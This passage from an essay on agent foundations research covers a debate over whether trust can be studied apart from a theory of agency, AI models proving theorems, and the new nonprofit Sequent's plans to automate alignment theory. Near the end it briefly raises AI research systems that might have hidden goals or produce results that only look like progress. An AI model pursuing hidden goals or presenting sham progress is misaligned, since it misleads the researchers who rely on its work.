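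Tsvi, another commenter, objected to the comparison with life. Before Darwin, biologists also had a large literature and many shared concepts, and Linnaeus had given them a system for classifying every species. A biologist of that time could have felt much as Wyeth does and still lacked the most important idea in the subject. Wyeth suspected that the theory of agency is already more formal and more unified than biology was in 1800, but admitted he didn't know enough history to be sure. Tsvi's warning is sound, but it applies to every science at any time, even when it is nearly complete. To show that the theory of agency is missing a central idea, one has to point to problems that existing ideas can't handle. Good candidates include the lack of any general account of what would have happened if a program had returned something else, but each is also a specific confusion of the kind Wyeth wants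 people to name.

The remaining disagreement was about strategy. Tsvi doubted that trust can be studied separately from agency, because a mind that modifies itself may remove whatever made it trustworthy. He thought only a theory of minds in general could identify which features last. Wyeth thought it was a mistake to study what a mind is when the goal is to understand trust. The tiling theorems of Demski and colleagues give Wyeth's view some support, since they establish conditions for self-trust without a complete theory of agency. But those conditions are restrictive, and relaxing them has led back to general problems such as logical uncertainty, as Tsvi would expect.

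### Proofs from machines

All these arguments assume that people will do the mathematics, which is becoming less true. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. AI has also begun to contribute to the theory of agents. Claude models wrote most of Duclaux and colleagues' machine-checked theory of programs that read one another's code, and GPT-6 Astra improved Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound.

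In each of these cases, the model had a precise problem to work on. The Erdős conjecture can be stated in one sentence, and Kosoy and Pathak had already defined their bandits and what counted as regret. But the central term in Altair's conjecture about agent structure still has no definition. A proof checker also can't test whether a definition captures what people care about. It would accept Conant and Ashby's theorem even though their "model" of a system may be a constant.

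The evidence on whether AI can help find good definitions is more limited and consists mainly of researchers' impressions. In a LessWrong discussion that began in March 2026, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, David Lorell's research partner reported that Lorell tries to hand something to a language model about once a day. The models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts the two researchers needed. Occasionally they completed a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. For anything novel they were almost always useless, stringing together relevant-sounding words that made no sense. After the release of two stronger models, Fable and Sol, the partner said that AI had dramatically sped up their coding but that little else had changed. Another participant, who was still testing both models, thought it was too early to judge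 them on new theory.

GPT-6 Astra's later discovery of a new bound shows that at least the verdict on novel proofs is out of date. There is less evidence about definitions. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), an October post from a MATS project, introduces new kinds of equilibrium for a player who fails to coordinate with their own future selves. Its author developed the mathematics "with substantial AI assistance", which may have included help with the definitions or may only have meant working out the consequences of definitions that a person thought of.

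Even a machine that only proves theorems can help people choose definitions. A researcher who suspects that a definition is too weak can have the machine derive its consequences, and if a constant response turns out to count as a model, the definition needs more work. Someone who once spent months on each candidate definition could go through dozens. For a theorist like Altair, this would give some of the feedback that his critics say he lacks. It would show that a definition is trivial or contradictory, but not whether it describes real AI systems.

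Sequent, a nonprofit research organisation, wants to automate both kinds of check. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. They announced it soon after the Erdős result, with plans for 40 to 80 staff within two years and an initial $100–150 million, far more than agent theorists have had. Agent foundations is one of several areas that interest them, along with learning theory and methods for supervising AI through debate. They think automated research produces many results that only look like progress, and that theory and experiment will expose different ones. They expect even a formal proof to describe only a toy version of a real system, so an experiment can always add something.

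They also suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. When they wrote, they thought AI models were clearly worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems and experiments are worth attempting. They plan to have people with good judgement direct the models, and to collect data that might teach the models that judgement.

Automation could also weaken MIRI's reason for leaving the field, which was that the research was too slow, if AI can do in months what used to take theorists years. But the same progress brings dangerous systems closer, so the theorists may gain no time overall. Sequent's founders are not confident that automation will work soon enough, even if the AI systems doing the research have no hidden goals, because mistakes of judgement are hard to catch. This doubt is partly why they chose to stay outside the big AI companies. If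 they find only obstacles to alignment, they want to be free to say so loudly.
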